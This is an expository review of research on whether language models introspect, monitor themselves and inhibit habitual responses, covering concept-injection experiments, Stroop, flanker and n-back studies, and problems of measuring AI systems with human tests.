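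Lindsey counts a report as introspective only if it meets four criteria. It must be accurate, and it must depend on the state it describes. A model that calls itself a language model only because it was trained to say so fails the second criterion. The model also can't have inferred the state from its own earlier output. Finally, it must register that it is in the state before reporting it. If an experimenter stimulates a model to say "love" and it completes "I am thinking about" with "love", the stimulation may have produced the word without the model first registering the thought. Lindsey has indirect evidence that models meet this criterion but doesn't claim to have demonstrated it.

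In Lindsey's experiments, reported in Anthropic's *Signs of introspection in large language models* (October 2025), Claude Opus 4.1 was one of the two best performers. It detected and correctly named the injected concept in about 20% of trials at the most effective layer and strength. The standard Claude models never claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials without an injection. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested.

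To test whether injecting a concept makes a model more likely to say yes to anything, Lindsey asked unrelated questions to which the model normally answers no, and found no increase in yes answers. But the model's reports of noticing injected concepts depended on preparing it first. When he asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, just 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the injected concept.

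In one failed trial, after an injection of the concept "ocean", the model denied detecting a thought and then remarked that the ocean was calm. The concept had affected its answer without the model reporting it.

Lindsey also studied a case in which models check their own output without being asked to introspect. He prefilled the model's response with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to say it. Opus 4.1 usually called the word an accident. If he injected the concept of bread into the activations before that word, the model more often accepted it as intended. Injecting the concept afterwards had no such effect. This suggests that the model compares its output with a record of what it was about to produce, which is a good candidate for error monitoring. The most effective layer was different from the one in the main experiment, so Lindsey thinks several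 narrow mechanisms are involved.

Another experiment comes closer to inhibition. Lindsey asked models to copy a sentence while either thinking about aquariums or not thinking about them. The models' activations represented aquariums more strongly when they were told to think about them, but the representation was often above its normal level even when they were told not to. In Opus 4.1 it faded by the final layer, so it didn't affect the output. This looks a little like holding back a thought, but it could also happen because the instruction mentions aquariums and the copying task gives the model little reason to write about them. Lindsey says that this kind of control may not require introspection.

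### Replications and criticism in 2026

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the main experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Counting only coherent answers, Qwen detected 4% to 54% of injections, depending on the layer, and Llama detected 4% to 32%. Neither model produced false positives in trials without an injection. But neither named the right concept more than 14% of the time at any layer, and "apple" made up 75% of the wrong concepts Qwen named.

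In another experiment, only on Qwen, Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection before the model began to answer. Detection hardly changed, but Qwen mentioned the right concept much less often when the injection was at later layers. They conclude that the models detect an anomaly without identifying it, and that the continuing injection then makes them more likely to produce the right word. Naming the concept correctly is therefore weak evidence that a model has read its own state.

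Their controls also showed a stronger tendency to answer yes than Lindsey had found. At one setting, 29% of Qwen's coherent answers affirmed that it felt as though it had hands, and 16% affirmed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Yes answers were more common for the real question than for these controls, so some of the effect remains, but it is smaller than the raw detection rate suggests.

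Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, looked for the circuit responsible in Gemma 3 27B, another open model. Lindsey is a co-author, so this is not an independent check on his work. They found "gate" features that push the model to answer no by default. Features in earlier layers respond to many different injected concepts and suppress the gates, which lets the model answer yes. Naming the concept relies on largely separate mechanisms in later layers.

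This circuit partly resembles conflict monitoring, since one part registers a disturbance and another controls the response. But in Botvinick's theory, detecting conflict changes how a person handles the next trial, whereas the circuit in Gemma, as Macar and colleagues describe it, changes the answer to a question about the injection.

The circuit comes from later training. Before it, the base model claimed to detect an injection about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. Afterwards, in one version of the test, the trained model detected 10.8% of injections with no false alarms. When Macar and colleagues removed the direction in its activations associated with refusing requests, detection rose to 63.8% and false alarms to 7.3%. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) similarly found in *Latent Introspection* that a model's internal probabilities can show that it has registered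 an injection even when it denies this in its written answer.

These results make it difficult to treat a detection rate as a measure of how much self-monitoring a model does. Much of the difference between 10.8% and 63.8% may reflect how readily the model reports a thought rather than how well it detects one. A behavioural test based only on the written answers would produce a low score without revealing the reason for it.

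*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) accepts that models can detect injections but questions whether this is introspection. A model might represent its own state, or it might only be sensitive to irregularity and report that. A fuse responds to an irregular current in its own circuit, but nobody would call that self-knowledge. In support of the simpler explanation, *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) cites evidence that models can't reliably tell interference with their activations from manipulation of their input text.

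*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) replies that detecting an internal change can be introspection if the report depends on the change internally and isn't a direct translation of it into an answer. The study traces detection to a small circuit found in three model families. The dispute is partly about what "self-monitoring" means. If it means tracking the state of one's own processing, detecting an anomaly is a very limited form of it, and much less than knowing whether an answer is likely to be right.

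### Whether models need inhibition at all

Park offers another reason to doubt that current models have these capacities. He says they show little inhibition or task-switching because they don't need either. Both matter to someone on a year-long project who has to set aside tasks that no longer serve the goal. Doing so requires episodic memory, the memory of particular events, which in people depends on the hippocampus. Park thinks language models have nothing equivalent. He compares their training to the slow formation of habits, and the text they can consult at one time to working memory. He expects the need for inhibition and switching to become obvious if models gain episodic memory and take on longer projects.

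The argument is plausible for long projects, but it doesn't cover all of inhibition. A Stroop trial creates a conflict between a habit and an instruction within a second or so, and people can resolve it without recalling events from previous days. A model with strong habits and a new instruction could face the same conflict inside a single prompt. Park's claim about inhibition is also brief, and it is best treated as a prediction because it doesn't rest on an experiment that adds episodic memory to a model and measures the effect on inhibition.

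### The functionalist reply

Functionalists in the philosophy of mind hold that a mental capacity is defined by what it does, including how it interacts with other states, rather than by what it is made of. A thermostat is a thermostat whether it uses a bending metal strip or a digital sensor. Functionalists can likewise count as inhibition anything that reliably lets a system follow its goal over a strong habit, even if it works nothing like the mechanism in Botvinick's theory.

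They can also point out that we say a dog has self-control when it waits beside a full bowl for permission to eat, though few of us could describe the mechanism. John Ridley Stroop published his colour-word experiments in 1935, more than sixty years before the conflict-monitoring theory. If researchers had to identify the mechanism first, they could not have attributed inhibition to anyone in the meantime. People are also poor at reporting their own mental processes, but we don't usually conclude that they have no self-monitoring. Lederman and Mahowald compare their results to the 1977 work of Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, who argued that people often make up explanations for their behaviour.

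Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, takes this approach, with tests modelled on animal research. In his Delegate Game, a model tries to maximise its team's score by either answering a hard question itself or passing it to a teammate whose record it has seen. A model that can use its own confidence should pass its teammate the questions it would get wrong. Ackerman controlled for visible signs of difficulty, such as topic and length, and compared the model's choices with whether it had answered the same questions correctly before. Many models did better than chance, but the highest correlation was only 0.3, where 1 would be perfect. The test does not ask for self-description, so a model can't succeed merely by imitating introspective writing.

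The comparison with animals is limited because similar behaviour is weaker evidence of a similar process in a language model than in a dog. A dog shares much of its brain structure and evolutionary history with us, while a language model shares neither and has learned from a vast amount of human writing, including descriptions of the tests. Functionalists can accept this, because they also need to know how a system would behave in other conditions, and they can't infer that from a single score.

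### What each side would accept as evidence

Someone who puts mechanism first would look for a part of the model that responds to competition between answers, and then interfere with it. If disabling that part made the model give more prepotent responses on incongruent trials but didn't affect congruent trials, that would be good evidence of inhibition, especially if the same part served the same function in several tasks. Macar and colleagues ran this kind of test on the detection of injected concepts, and identified components about 70% of the way through the model that are necessary and sufficient for it.

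Park would also accept some behavioural evidence, if researchers controlled the training. He proposes, for example, training a model without any multiplication problems, teaching it addition and the definition of multiplication, and seeing whether it can multiply. Success would be strong evidence that the model was reasoning from the definition. For a similar test of inhibition, researchers would need to train a habit into a model and then give the model an instruction it had never seen, telling it to override the habit.

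A functionalist would accept a broad pattern of behaviour as evidence of a control capacity, even if researchers hadn't identified the circuit behind it. The model should hold back a habitual response in unfamiliar formats, make more mistakes as the habit gets stronger, and do better when it has more reason to be careful. Ackerman shows that researchers also have to rule out simpler cues as an explanation. Evidence from inside the model could still change a functionalist's mind, for example by showing that the model had never processed the distracting word.

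The two sides would still disagree about a model that passed every such test through a mechanism unlike any in the human brain. A functionalist would say the model has inhibition, and someone who requires the human mechanism would say it doesn't. Someone who requires only that responses really compete would first want to know whether the losing response had ever been active.

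## The view that human tests do not measure the same thing in AI systems

A researcher can object to ranking AI systems by human tests without taking a position on mechanism. Even if a language model has inhibition, a go/no-go test that measures inhibition well in people may measure something else in the model. Or it may measure inhibition on a different scale, so that a score of 80 indicates a different level of inhibition in the model than in a person.

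### Equal scores and unequal capacities

Psychologists faced this problem long before language models existed, for example when they translated a test and gave it in another country. They write the condition of measurement invariance as:

f(X | θ, group) = f(X | θ)

X is the test score, θ is the capacity behind it, and f is the distribution of scores. The equation requires test-takers with the same capacity to have the same distribution of scores, whichever group they belong to. The groups can still have different averages. For example, invariance holds if ten-year-olds score lower than adults on a go/no-go test only because they have less inhibition. It fails if children and adults with equal inhibition have different distributions of scores, perhaps because the keys are too far apart for small hands.

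An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a person's chance of getting an item right is 1 / (1 + exp(−θ)), so someone with θ = 1 scores 73% on average. Model A met half of the items and their answers in training, and gets those right whatever its capacity. Its expected score is therefore:

0.5 + 0.5 × 1 / (1 + exp(−θ))

Model A gets the same 73% score as the person, with a capacity of only −0.15. If human capacity again follows a normal curve with θ = 1 at the 84th percentile, Model A's capacity matches that of someone at the 44th percentile.

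Model B has a capacity of 1 and has never seen the items, but it misreads 30% of them and gets those wrong. It scores 0.7 × 73%, or 51%, about the same as an average person. The test therefore ranks the two models in the wrong order and misplaces both relative to people.

Researchers cannot observe θ directly, so they check for differences between people and models in which items each group gets right and wrong. If items work the same way in both groups, the items that are harder for people should also be harder for models. Digit span, a memory test in which the participant repeats a list of digits forwards or backwards, doesn't fit this pattern. Hou and colleagues found that models repeated 75% of nine-digit lists correctly, while people managed 33%. But models correctly reversed only 61% of three-digit lists, while people reversed 96%. The harder task for people was the easier one for models,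 so a combined digit-span score would not mean the same thing for both.

Hou and colleagues also point out that nobody gave the text versions of their tests to people. Some of the differences they report may therefore come from rewriting the tests rather than from the models.

### Test items in the training data

Contamination occurs when a model's training data include the test items. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that their published materials may have been in the training data, and they did not test for this.

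The risk that a model has already learned the answers varies between tests. In a well-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people first think that the ball costs 10 cents and have to override that answer to reach the right one, 5 cents. A model trained on many discussions of the puzzle can produce "5 cents" without overriding anything. An n-back test with freshly generated letters, by contrast, has no answers that the model could have learned in training.

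New items don't remove the problem completely. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, used a version in which a chair and a coat cost $13 together and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. A model can't recall the answer, $1.50, from the original puzzle, but it may recall how to work it out. The held-out items that Burnell and colleagues propose therefore protect against remembered answers more than against remembered methods. Models also differ in their training data, so contamination can distort comparisons between models as well as comparisons with people.

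### Skills that a test needs but does not aim at

Contamination usually raises scores, while auxiliary demands tend to lower them. An auxiliary demand is a difficulty unrelated to the capacity a test is meant to measure. In Hu and Frank's example, larger numbers make an arithmetic test harder, but turning the sums into word problems adds an auxiliary demand, because the test-taker must also understand the story. Developmental psychologists have long worried that young children fail tests because of such demands.

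Hu and Frank tested the same abilities in more and less demanding ways. In the more demanding version of the chair-and-coat puzzle, the model had to write an answer. In the less demanding version, they compared the probabilities the model assigned to the correct answer and to the intuitive but wrong one, $3, and counted a success if the correct answer was more probable. They also used both methods for puzzles about patterns of digits.

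To test grammar, they compared the probabilities a model gave to sentences such as "Rachelle had bought that chair" and "Rachelle had bought that chairs", and separately asked the model which sentence was more grammatical. They did something similar for predicting the last word of a passage. Across the four kinds of task, models did worse with the more demanding method, and the gap was largest for models with fewer parameters and less training data.

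This pattern is a problem for graded scores. If a small model loses 20 points to auxiliary demands and a large one loses 5, then 15 points of the difference between their scores do not reflect the capacity being tested.

Whether a demand counts as auxiliary depends on the capacity being tested. Hu and Frank mention holding back a response as a demand that can hide a child's other abilities, but in a Stroop test this inhibition is what the researcher wants to measure. Comparing the probabilities a model gives to possible answers might also remove part of what a test of inhibition should include. A model that gives $1.50 a higher probability than $3 may still write something else, and its written answer is what matters to anyone relying on its self-control.

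The flanker task shows how hard it can be to separate the two kinds of demand. In *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*, De Langis, Park and colleagues (2025) gave six open models a version with letters. The model has to respond to the middle letter of a string such as BBCBB, where X and C call for one response and B and V for another. The models were almost perfect when all the letters called for the same response. When the surrounding letters called for the other response, the models got about 40% to 60% right, compared with 93% to 96% for people in earlier studies.

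This looks like weak inhibition, but de Langis and colleagues note that the models may have trouble with the idea of a centre. The easier strings can't rule this out, because any letter in XXCXX leads to the correct response. Researchers could check by asking the models just to name the middle letter. If a model failed, they would need a different test to assess its inhibition.

### Misunderstood instructions in the n-back task

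The most detailed study of a test measuring the wrong thing concerns working memory. Dongyu Gong and colleagues reported in 2024 that GPT-3.5 did much worse as the n-back task went from one step back to three, and concluded that it had a working-memory limit of about three items, similar to people's. In *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?*, Hu and Lewis (2024) suspected that some models were not doing the assigned task.

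They tested eight models on Gong's material, with 50 sequences of 24 letters for each version of the task. In each sequence, exactly eight letters matched the one *n* steps earlier. Before each sequence, the model saw instructions and a complete worked example. Each answer had to name both letters being compared, as in "a and k are different". This showed which earlier letter the model had retrieved, whereas a bare "different" could be right by luck.

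All eight models were perfect on the 1-back task, but they differed greatly after that. The table gives the percentage of times they retrieved the right letter.

| Model | 2-back | 3-back |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 14B | 9 | 8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14 | 17 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 15 | 20 |
| Qwen 1.5 32B | 14 | 22 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 51 | 43 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 57 | 36 |
| Qwen 2 72B | 81 | 84 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 99 | 93 |

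Hu and Lewis examined the mistakes of one model from each level of performance. The weakest, Qwen 1.5 14B, almost always named the letter one step back, as in the 1-back task, even when the instructions asked for the letter two or three steps back. It also assigned the highest probability to answers that fitted the 1-back task, despite being given a worked example of the correct task.

Hu and Lewis then gave Qwen 1.5 14B a practice session closer to the one human participants get, using four-letter sequences and correcting the model after each attempt. In ten attempts, it never got two in a row right. They concluded that the model had failed to understand the task, because a person who made the same systematic mistake would seem to have misunderstood the instructions.

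Gemma 2 27B had a different problem. It usually began the 2-back task correctly, but about halfway through the sequence it was more likely to give a 1-back answer. To find out why, Hu and Lewis replaced its earlier answers with ones that fitted the 1-back task. The more answers they replaced, the more often the model then gave 1-back answers. A history of correct 2-back answers had a much weaker effect in keeping it on the 2-back task.

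They also tested the best model, Llama 3.1 70B, up to 10-back. It retrieved the right letter 57% of the time, and 72% after seeing worked examples of every easier version. Its accuracy in saying "identical" or "different" was 72% without the extra examples and 85% with them. A model that always said "different" would be right 67% of the time, so accuracy without the extra examples was only slightly better than that. The retrieval figure is better evidence that the model was doing the task, because it could hardly have named the right letter so often by guessing.

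These results undermine the claim that a low n-back score reveals a small working memory, but they don't rule out that poor control contributed to the low scores. Burnell and colleagues list keeping hold of a goal during a repetitive task under executive functions, and Gemma's drift from one rule to another looks like a failure to do this. The score may therefore contain useful information about the ability to maintain a goal, even though the test is meant to measure working memory.

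Copying the human procedure more closely does not reliably solve the problem either, because a method that helps people understand a task can make it harder for a model. When Hu and Lewis replaced the full worked example with the practice session, Llama 3.1 70B fell from 93% to 62% on the 3-back task.

### Visible history and missing deadlines

Leaving the earlier letters in view removes the memory load from the n-back task, but a model's old mistakes can then lead to new ones, as Gemma's performance shows. The change can therefore make a test easier for one model and harder for another.

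A test of learning may not measure learning in a model that can still see the material. In the California Verbal Learning Test, a participant hears a list of 16 words five times and tries to recall it after each reading. Hou and colleagues report that people remembered about seven words on the first trial and gained about 1.5 words with each repetition. Models, which could still see the list, produced 13.5 words on the first trial and then got slightly worse. Their total was high, but their scores lacked the rise that shows learning in people, so Hou and colleagues do not interpret the results as a measure of learning.

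Time limits are harder to reproduce. When Hu and Lewis had models list the most recent letters before each comparison, accuracy improved greatly, even for the weakest models. People might also do better if they could recite the last three letters at each step, but they don't have time in a normal n-back test, so this format removes much of the difficulty that the human test depends on.

De Langis and colleagues tried to make the test conditions for models and people more alike by excluding reasoning models and not asking the other models to write out their steps. Their human comparisons came from tests that demand quick responses, with typical reaction times in the flanker task of 300 to 500 milliseconds. The restrictions help, but a model that can't write out its reasoning is not necessarily in the same position as a person in a hurry. People under a deadline have to choose between speed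 and accuracy and can respond before they have finished working out the answer, while a model without a reasoning stage still does all its usual computation for each token. Allowing reasoning has the opposite drawback of giving the model time to reflect, so neither condition is clearly equivalent to the human test.

### Wider evidence on validity

Tests made for language models can have these problems too. In *Measuring what matters*, Andrew Bean and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. They found that vague definitions, unsuitable tasks and poor scoring often undermined researchers' conclusions, and that only about 16% of the benchmark papers used statistical tests to compare models. Replacing human tests with new ones would therefore not be enough to ensure construct validity.

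In *Do psychometric tests work for large language models?*, Jana Jung and colleagues (2026) gave models established human questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality, and compared the scores with the models' behaviour in related practical tasks. The scores were moderately stable when the researchers changed the wording, but they did not match the behaviour. In some cases the relationship was reversed, so a model with a less sexist score could behave in a more sexist way.

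This warning is serious, but it applies less directly to performance tests. A model may have learned which answers to an attitude questionnaire people approve of, but a Stroop item has a right answer, which a model can't produce merely by describing itself favourably. Researchers still have to test separately whether performance on such items is related to behaviour elsewhere. Tests can also be poor at ranking individuals among the people they were designed for, so a test's failure to rank models well is not always due to the models.

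### Self-control in 36 species

Animal researchers have already tried using the same test of inhibition on very different minds. *The evolution of self-control* (2014), by Evan MacLean and colleagues, compared 36 species, from small birds to elephants and great apes. One of its tests was a version of the hidden-object task in which human infants keep reaching for the old hiding place.

In the other test, an animal first learned to get food out of an opaque cylinder by going to the open end. It then faced a transparent cylinder and had to hold back from reaching straight for the visible food, which would make it bump into the wall. Species with larger brains generally did better, and absolute brain size predicted performance better than brain size relative to body size.

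Later work raised doubts about what the cylinder measures. In *Do detour tasks provide accurate assays of inhibitory control?* (2018), Jayden van Horik and colleagues tested pheasants they had raised under the same conditions. The birds did better on a task with a transparent obstacle if they had already encountered a different one. Birds that were more persistent in another task made more attempts to reach the food directly. A bird's performance with the cylinder poorly predicted its performance with a transparent barrier, although both tasks are supposed to measure inhibition.

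A bird that bumps into the transparent cylinder may lack inhibition, but it may also lack experience of transparent things or be especially keen to get the food. Researchers can control for some of these differences by raising animals in the same way, but this is much harder when comparing a sparrow with an elephant. Comparing language models with humans is similarly difficult, because the models' training differs from human experience in more ways than researchers can match. The animal research also suggests that researchers could deliberately vary experience and motivation and measure how much they change the score.

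### Rating tasks by what they demand

If human norms are a poor scale for machines, researchers could instead measure how demanding each task is and how much of that demand a system can meet. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) developed such a method in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* and later published it in *Nature*.

Zhou and colleagues wrote 18 rubrics, each describing one kind of demand at levels from 0 to "5 or above", with three example questions per level. Eleven rubrics cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, attention and metacognition, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two cover how unusual a question is, which guards against contamination, and how much work it involves. Ten easy additions are more likely to produce a mistake than one, but they don't require better arithmetic. They also rated how hard each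 answer is to guess.

GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. To check its ratings, five people rated a sample and agreed on a level for each question. Agreement between their ratings and GPT-4o's averaged 0.86, where 1 is perfect.

To calculate a system's ability on one scale, Zhou and colleagues keep only the questions whose level on that scale is at least as high as on any other. A question with level 4 for logic and level 5 for chemistry would not count towards logic, because a wrong answer might come from a lack of chemistry knowledge. They then fit a falling S-shaped curve to the success rates at each level. The system's ability is the level where the curve crosses 50%.

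Suppose a system gets 95% of level-1 questions right, 88% at level 2, 73% at level 3, 50% at level 4 and 27% at level 5. Its ability is 4, the level at which it gets half the questions right.

Ability has an advantage over a percentage score because it does not depend on the mix of questions. On natural science, Llama 3.1 405B got 62% right and had an ability of 4.3. If the researchers had added many copies of the level-5 questions, its percentage would have fallen below 40%, but its success rate at each level and its ability would have stayed the same. Unlike a percentile, ability also does not depend on which other systems or people take the test.

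According to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks*, researchers' tests demanded very different levels of the same abilities, which helps explain why they have disagreed about whether AI can reason.

Zhou and colleagues tested whether the ratings could predict which questions a model would get right. For each of 15 models, they trained a simple statistical program to predict the model's results on some questions from their rated demands, then applied it to others. They compared it with two programs that used the text of the questions, one a fine-tuned language model and the other based on the meanings of individual words. The figures below are AUROCs, averaged across models with more weight given to the more accurate ones. An AUROC is the probability that a program gives a higher chance of success to a randomly chosen question the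 model got right than to a randomly chosen one it got wrong.

| Basis for the prediction | Similar questions | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated demands | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Fine-tuned language model | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Word meanings | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |

Predictions from the demand ratings were no better than the fine-tuned model's on similar questions, but they worsened less on unfamiliar ones. Predictions for reasoning models worsened more, with the AUROC for OpenAI's o1 falling from 0.85 on similar questions to 0.71 on new benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues attribute this partly to a shortage of questions hard enough for such models. o1 is now old and already got 84% of the questions right, so current systems would need a harder set.

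Good predictions are evidence that the ratings reflect real differences in difficulty, but they don't validate each scale separately. Zhou and colleagues report that six of the dimensions predict almost as well as the full set. Demands for metacognition also tended to rise with demands for abstraction. Results on the "calibrating knowns and unknowns" scale depend on whether a model answers correctly, not on whether its confidence tracks its errors. A model with enough knowledge of the subject could therefore do well on it with little self-monitoring.

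The method also leaves out much of what this kind of battery aims to measure. It has no scale for inhibition or for switching rules, and Zhou and colleagues consider working memory "not very insightful" as a category for AI. They invite others to add scales, but one for inhibition would be difficult to add, because the inhibition an item demands depends on the strength of the habit to be overridden, which differs between systems. For example, a visitor from Paris has to override the habit of looking left first when crossing a London street, while a Londoner does not. A rubric could rate how strong the habit is in a typical adult, but the scale would then depend on a human norm again. Researchers might instead have to measure the strength of each model's habits before rating the items.

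### What comparison with people still adds

The demand scales partly depend on people. Zhou and colleagues based them on ideas from psychology as well as AI, wanted people to be able to understand them, and rated the amount of work in a question by how long a competent person would take to answer it. They argue that the scales are independent of how well any group of people performs, which is a narrower claim than saying the scales don't depend on people at all.

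Defenders of human comparison can reply that an ability of 4.3 means little to someone deciding whether to use a system. An employer may want to know whether the system is better than the staff who do the job now. One solution is to give the rated questions to people and calculate their abilities in the same way. This would also test the scales, because if people's success didn't fall as the level rose, the levels would not measure the same kind of difficulty for people and machines.

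Some comparisons don't assume that a test measures the same capacity in people and AI systems. For example, a system can score higher than 84% of adults on a test whether or not it uses the same capacity they do. Measurement invariance becomes necessary when someone concludes that the system has more inhibition than most adults, or expects it to behave in other situations as a person with the same score would. Burnell and colleagues' advice to test a system on the work it will do avoids some of the risk of drawing such conclusions wrongly, but a short battery is most useful when its scores apply beyond the battery.

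Human results can also reveal problems that are hard to see from the models' scores alone. In Hou and colleagues' 2-back test, both people and models showed the expected effect, saying "match" more often to lures than to ordinary non-matching letters. But models wrongly said "match" to 33% of the ordinary letters, compared with 7% for people. This comparison helps researchers decide which mistakes to investigate, though it doesn't explain why the models make them.

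## Whether models can hold back a prepotent response

A test of inhibition only works if the system being tested has a strong response to hold back. In a language model, the obvious candidate is the continuation that its training makes most likely. After "Roses are red, violets are", almost any model will give "blue" a very high probability, because the rhyme appears many times in its training data. An instruction to end the line with a different colour conflicts with that response. Models trained as assistants also usually reply in the language of the question, so an English question that asks for a reply in French creates a similar conflict.

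### Measuring the habit before testing restraint

A response that is prepotent in people, such as reading a colour word, may not be prepotent in a model. The model's training could have given it the same habit, the opposite habit or none. A tester can check by presenting the item without the instruction to override the habit and seeing how the model responds.

*Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision Language Models* (2026) contains something close to this baseline for vision-language models, which take images as well as text. The prompt was "What color is the word in this image?", which is deliberately ambiguous because the color of the word BLUE in red ink could be its ink or its meaning. On the 90 incongruent images, every model except LLaVA gave the word's meaning more often than the ink. LLaVA named the ink on 54.4% of them.

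These results are a better measure of habit than of self-control, because the question doesn't include an instruction to ignore the word. For most of these models, reading the word was the stronger response. LLaVA had almost no preference, so a Stroop test would require less inhibition from it, and a good score would be weaker evidence of self-control.

Where a tester can see a model's probabilities, the strength of the habit can be a number:

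habit strength = ln(P(word) / P(ink))

Suppose that, without an instruction to name the ink, Model A gives the written word a probability of 0.90 and the ink colour 0.05, for a habit strength of about 2.9. Model B gives them 0.50 and 0.40, for a habit strength of about 0.2. With the instruction, both models give the word 0.20 and the ink colour 0.75, for a habit strength of about −1.3. Both now name the ink and get the same score, but the instruction lowered Model A's habit strength by 4.2 and Model B's by only 1.5.

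*Conflict Adaptation in Vision-Language Models* (2025) also uses probabilities. It tests 13 open models on images that each contain two coloured words, and scores each model by the log probability it gives to the correct ink colour of the second word. This score can show a pull towards the wrong answer even when the model answers correctly.

A model that is only guessing between two answers will be right about half the time. If it scores well below half on incongruent trials, it must be favoring the distracting answer.

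### Long lists of coloured words

The best-known evidence against inhibition in language models comes from *Deficient Executive Control in Transformer Attention* (Patel, Wang and Fan, 2025), a preprint whose final version appeared in PNAS Nexus in 2026. The researchers gave GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two leading models at the time, images of word lists and asked them either to read the words or to name their colours. According to *Advanced AI models suffer a near-total collapse on classic psychology test* (Dolan, 2026), the lists had one to forty words and came in five conditions: colour words in matching ink, colour words in mismatched ink, a mixture of the two, neutral office words, and strings of the letter X.

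TechRadar's *AIs like ChatGPT fall apart in classic 'Stroop' psychological test* reports that, for colour words printed in mismatched colours, GPT-4o named 91% of the print colours correctly in lists of five words, 57% in lists of ten, 22% in lists of twenty and 15% in lists of forty. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 76% at twenty words and 24% at forty. People stay at around 95% even in tests that last up to an hour.

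Published accounts give different accuracy figures for the longest lists, though both show a steep decline. Dolan reports 1% for GPT-4o at both twenty and forty words, and 10% for Claude at forty. PNAS Nexus' press release, *AI fails classic attention test*, reports higher figures and says that accuracy on mismatched words fell to nearly zero when a list also contained matching ones. Dolan's figures may come from these mixed lists, although he describes them as results for mismatched lists.

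The other conditions show that the models could see the ink colours and work through a list, so their errors came from the words. The journal abstract, reproduced in Neuroscience News' *Stroop Test Exposes Inherent LLM Flaw*, reports near-perfect word reading and excellent accuracy on matching words, even in long lists. A model can get matching words right by reading them, so the strings of X are a better check. They contain no colour word, and the models named their colours almost perfectly.

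In September 2025, Patel and colleagues ran a smaller test of GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. TechRadar reports that they found only "slight" improvements. Those models are no longer current either, so it is unclear how today's models would do on the same lists.

### Does the collapse show that a mechanism is missing?

Patel and colleagues conclude in a preprint that artificial attention lacks executive control. The language models they tested are transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to set how much each part of the input influences each step of processing. Patel argued to Dolan that attention can only weaken the influence of the written word, while human executive control can impose the goal from the start and suppress the word.

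This explanation fits the decline, because a weak constraint might hold against five distracting words and fail against forty. But it also means that the models have some control, since without any, GPT-4o should have failed on five words as well. The claim is worded more carefully in the journal abstract than in the preprint, and describes transformers as limited in resolving conflict "across extended contexts".

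The limit is also hard to attribute to the architecture alone. Two transformers differed by 54 percentage points on lists of twenty words, so something else, such as training or size, must have a large effect on where the collapse begins. Patel accepts that models could probably handle longer lists with more training data, but he thinks they would gain a skill specific to the task rather than a general form of control. He may be right, but results from one kind of task can't establish this. Researchers would have to train a model on long Stroop lists and then test it on a different kind of conflict task.

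The model's own earlier answers could also explain much of the decline. If the chance of error on each word were fixed, accuracy would be the same at every list length, so something must get worse as the list grows. In the n-back experiments of Hu and Lewis, a model that had already given several answers under the wrong rule became more likely to keep using it. Likewise, a model that reads out two words by mistake may then keep reading. Strings of X would not cause this problem, because they contain no colour word to read. Mixed lists could make it worse, because when a word matches its colour, the correct answer is the same as the word itself.

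A researcher could test this by replacing the model's earlier answers with correct ones before it names the next colour. If accuracy at the fortieth word returned to the level of the fifth, most of the collapse would come from earlier mistakes causing later ones. The first error would still be a failure of inhibition, but the other thirty errors would not be independent evidence of it. Scoring could exaggerate the effect further if skipping one word put every later answer in the wrong position.

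In one conversation from January 2025, shown with the PNAS Nexus release, Claude 3.5 Sonnet received an image of ten colour words printed in mismatched colours, with no instructions. It recognised the Stroop task and listed the words with their colours, but got only seven of the ten right. One conversation is weak evidence of how often such mistakes happen, but it suggests that reading about the Stroop task in training is not enough for a model to do it well.

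The results changed when the models wrote and ran code. Patel told Dolan that they then tended to solve the task perfectly, though some were inconsistent about using code. Patel regards both code and written reasoning as ways of avoiding the test.

The argument that a model can pass a Stroop test without inhibiting a response is persuasive when the model uses code, because a program that reads the colour of the pixels never processes the word. Written reasoning is a harder case. A model that writes "BLUE, printed in red, so the answer is red" has taken in both the word and the ink and then followed the instruction. A person who paused to do the same would normally get credit for self-control. Testers could avoid this dispute by reporting separate scores without written reasoning, with it, and with code.

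### CogBattery's conflict tests

Patel and colleagues tested a few famous models in depth, whereas for CogBattery, Hou and colleagues tested 54 models from 23 families, including Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral. All are open-weight, so anyone can download them, and they range from 0.36 billion to 141 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Hou and colleagues used text versions of 13 tasks covering working memory, cognitive control, episodic memory, social reasoning and metacognition.

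No group of people had taken all 13 tasks, so Hou and colleagues compared the models' results on each task with published human data from that task's source study. For the three cognitive-control tasks, the human data come from about 520 people in a large project on self-regulation. The models received trial sequences that participants in that project had seen.

The table gives the main results as percentages.

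| Measure | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Stroop: correct on congruent trials | 97.6 | 92.6 |
| Stroop: correct on incongruent trials | 92.5 | 55.5 |
| Stroop: answered with the written word on incongruent trials | 4.2 | 37.6 |
| Flanker: extra errors caused by conflict | 5.9 | 12.5 |
| Go/no-go: false alarms | 21.4 | 25.4 |

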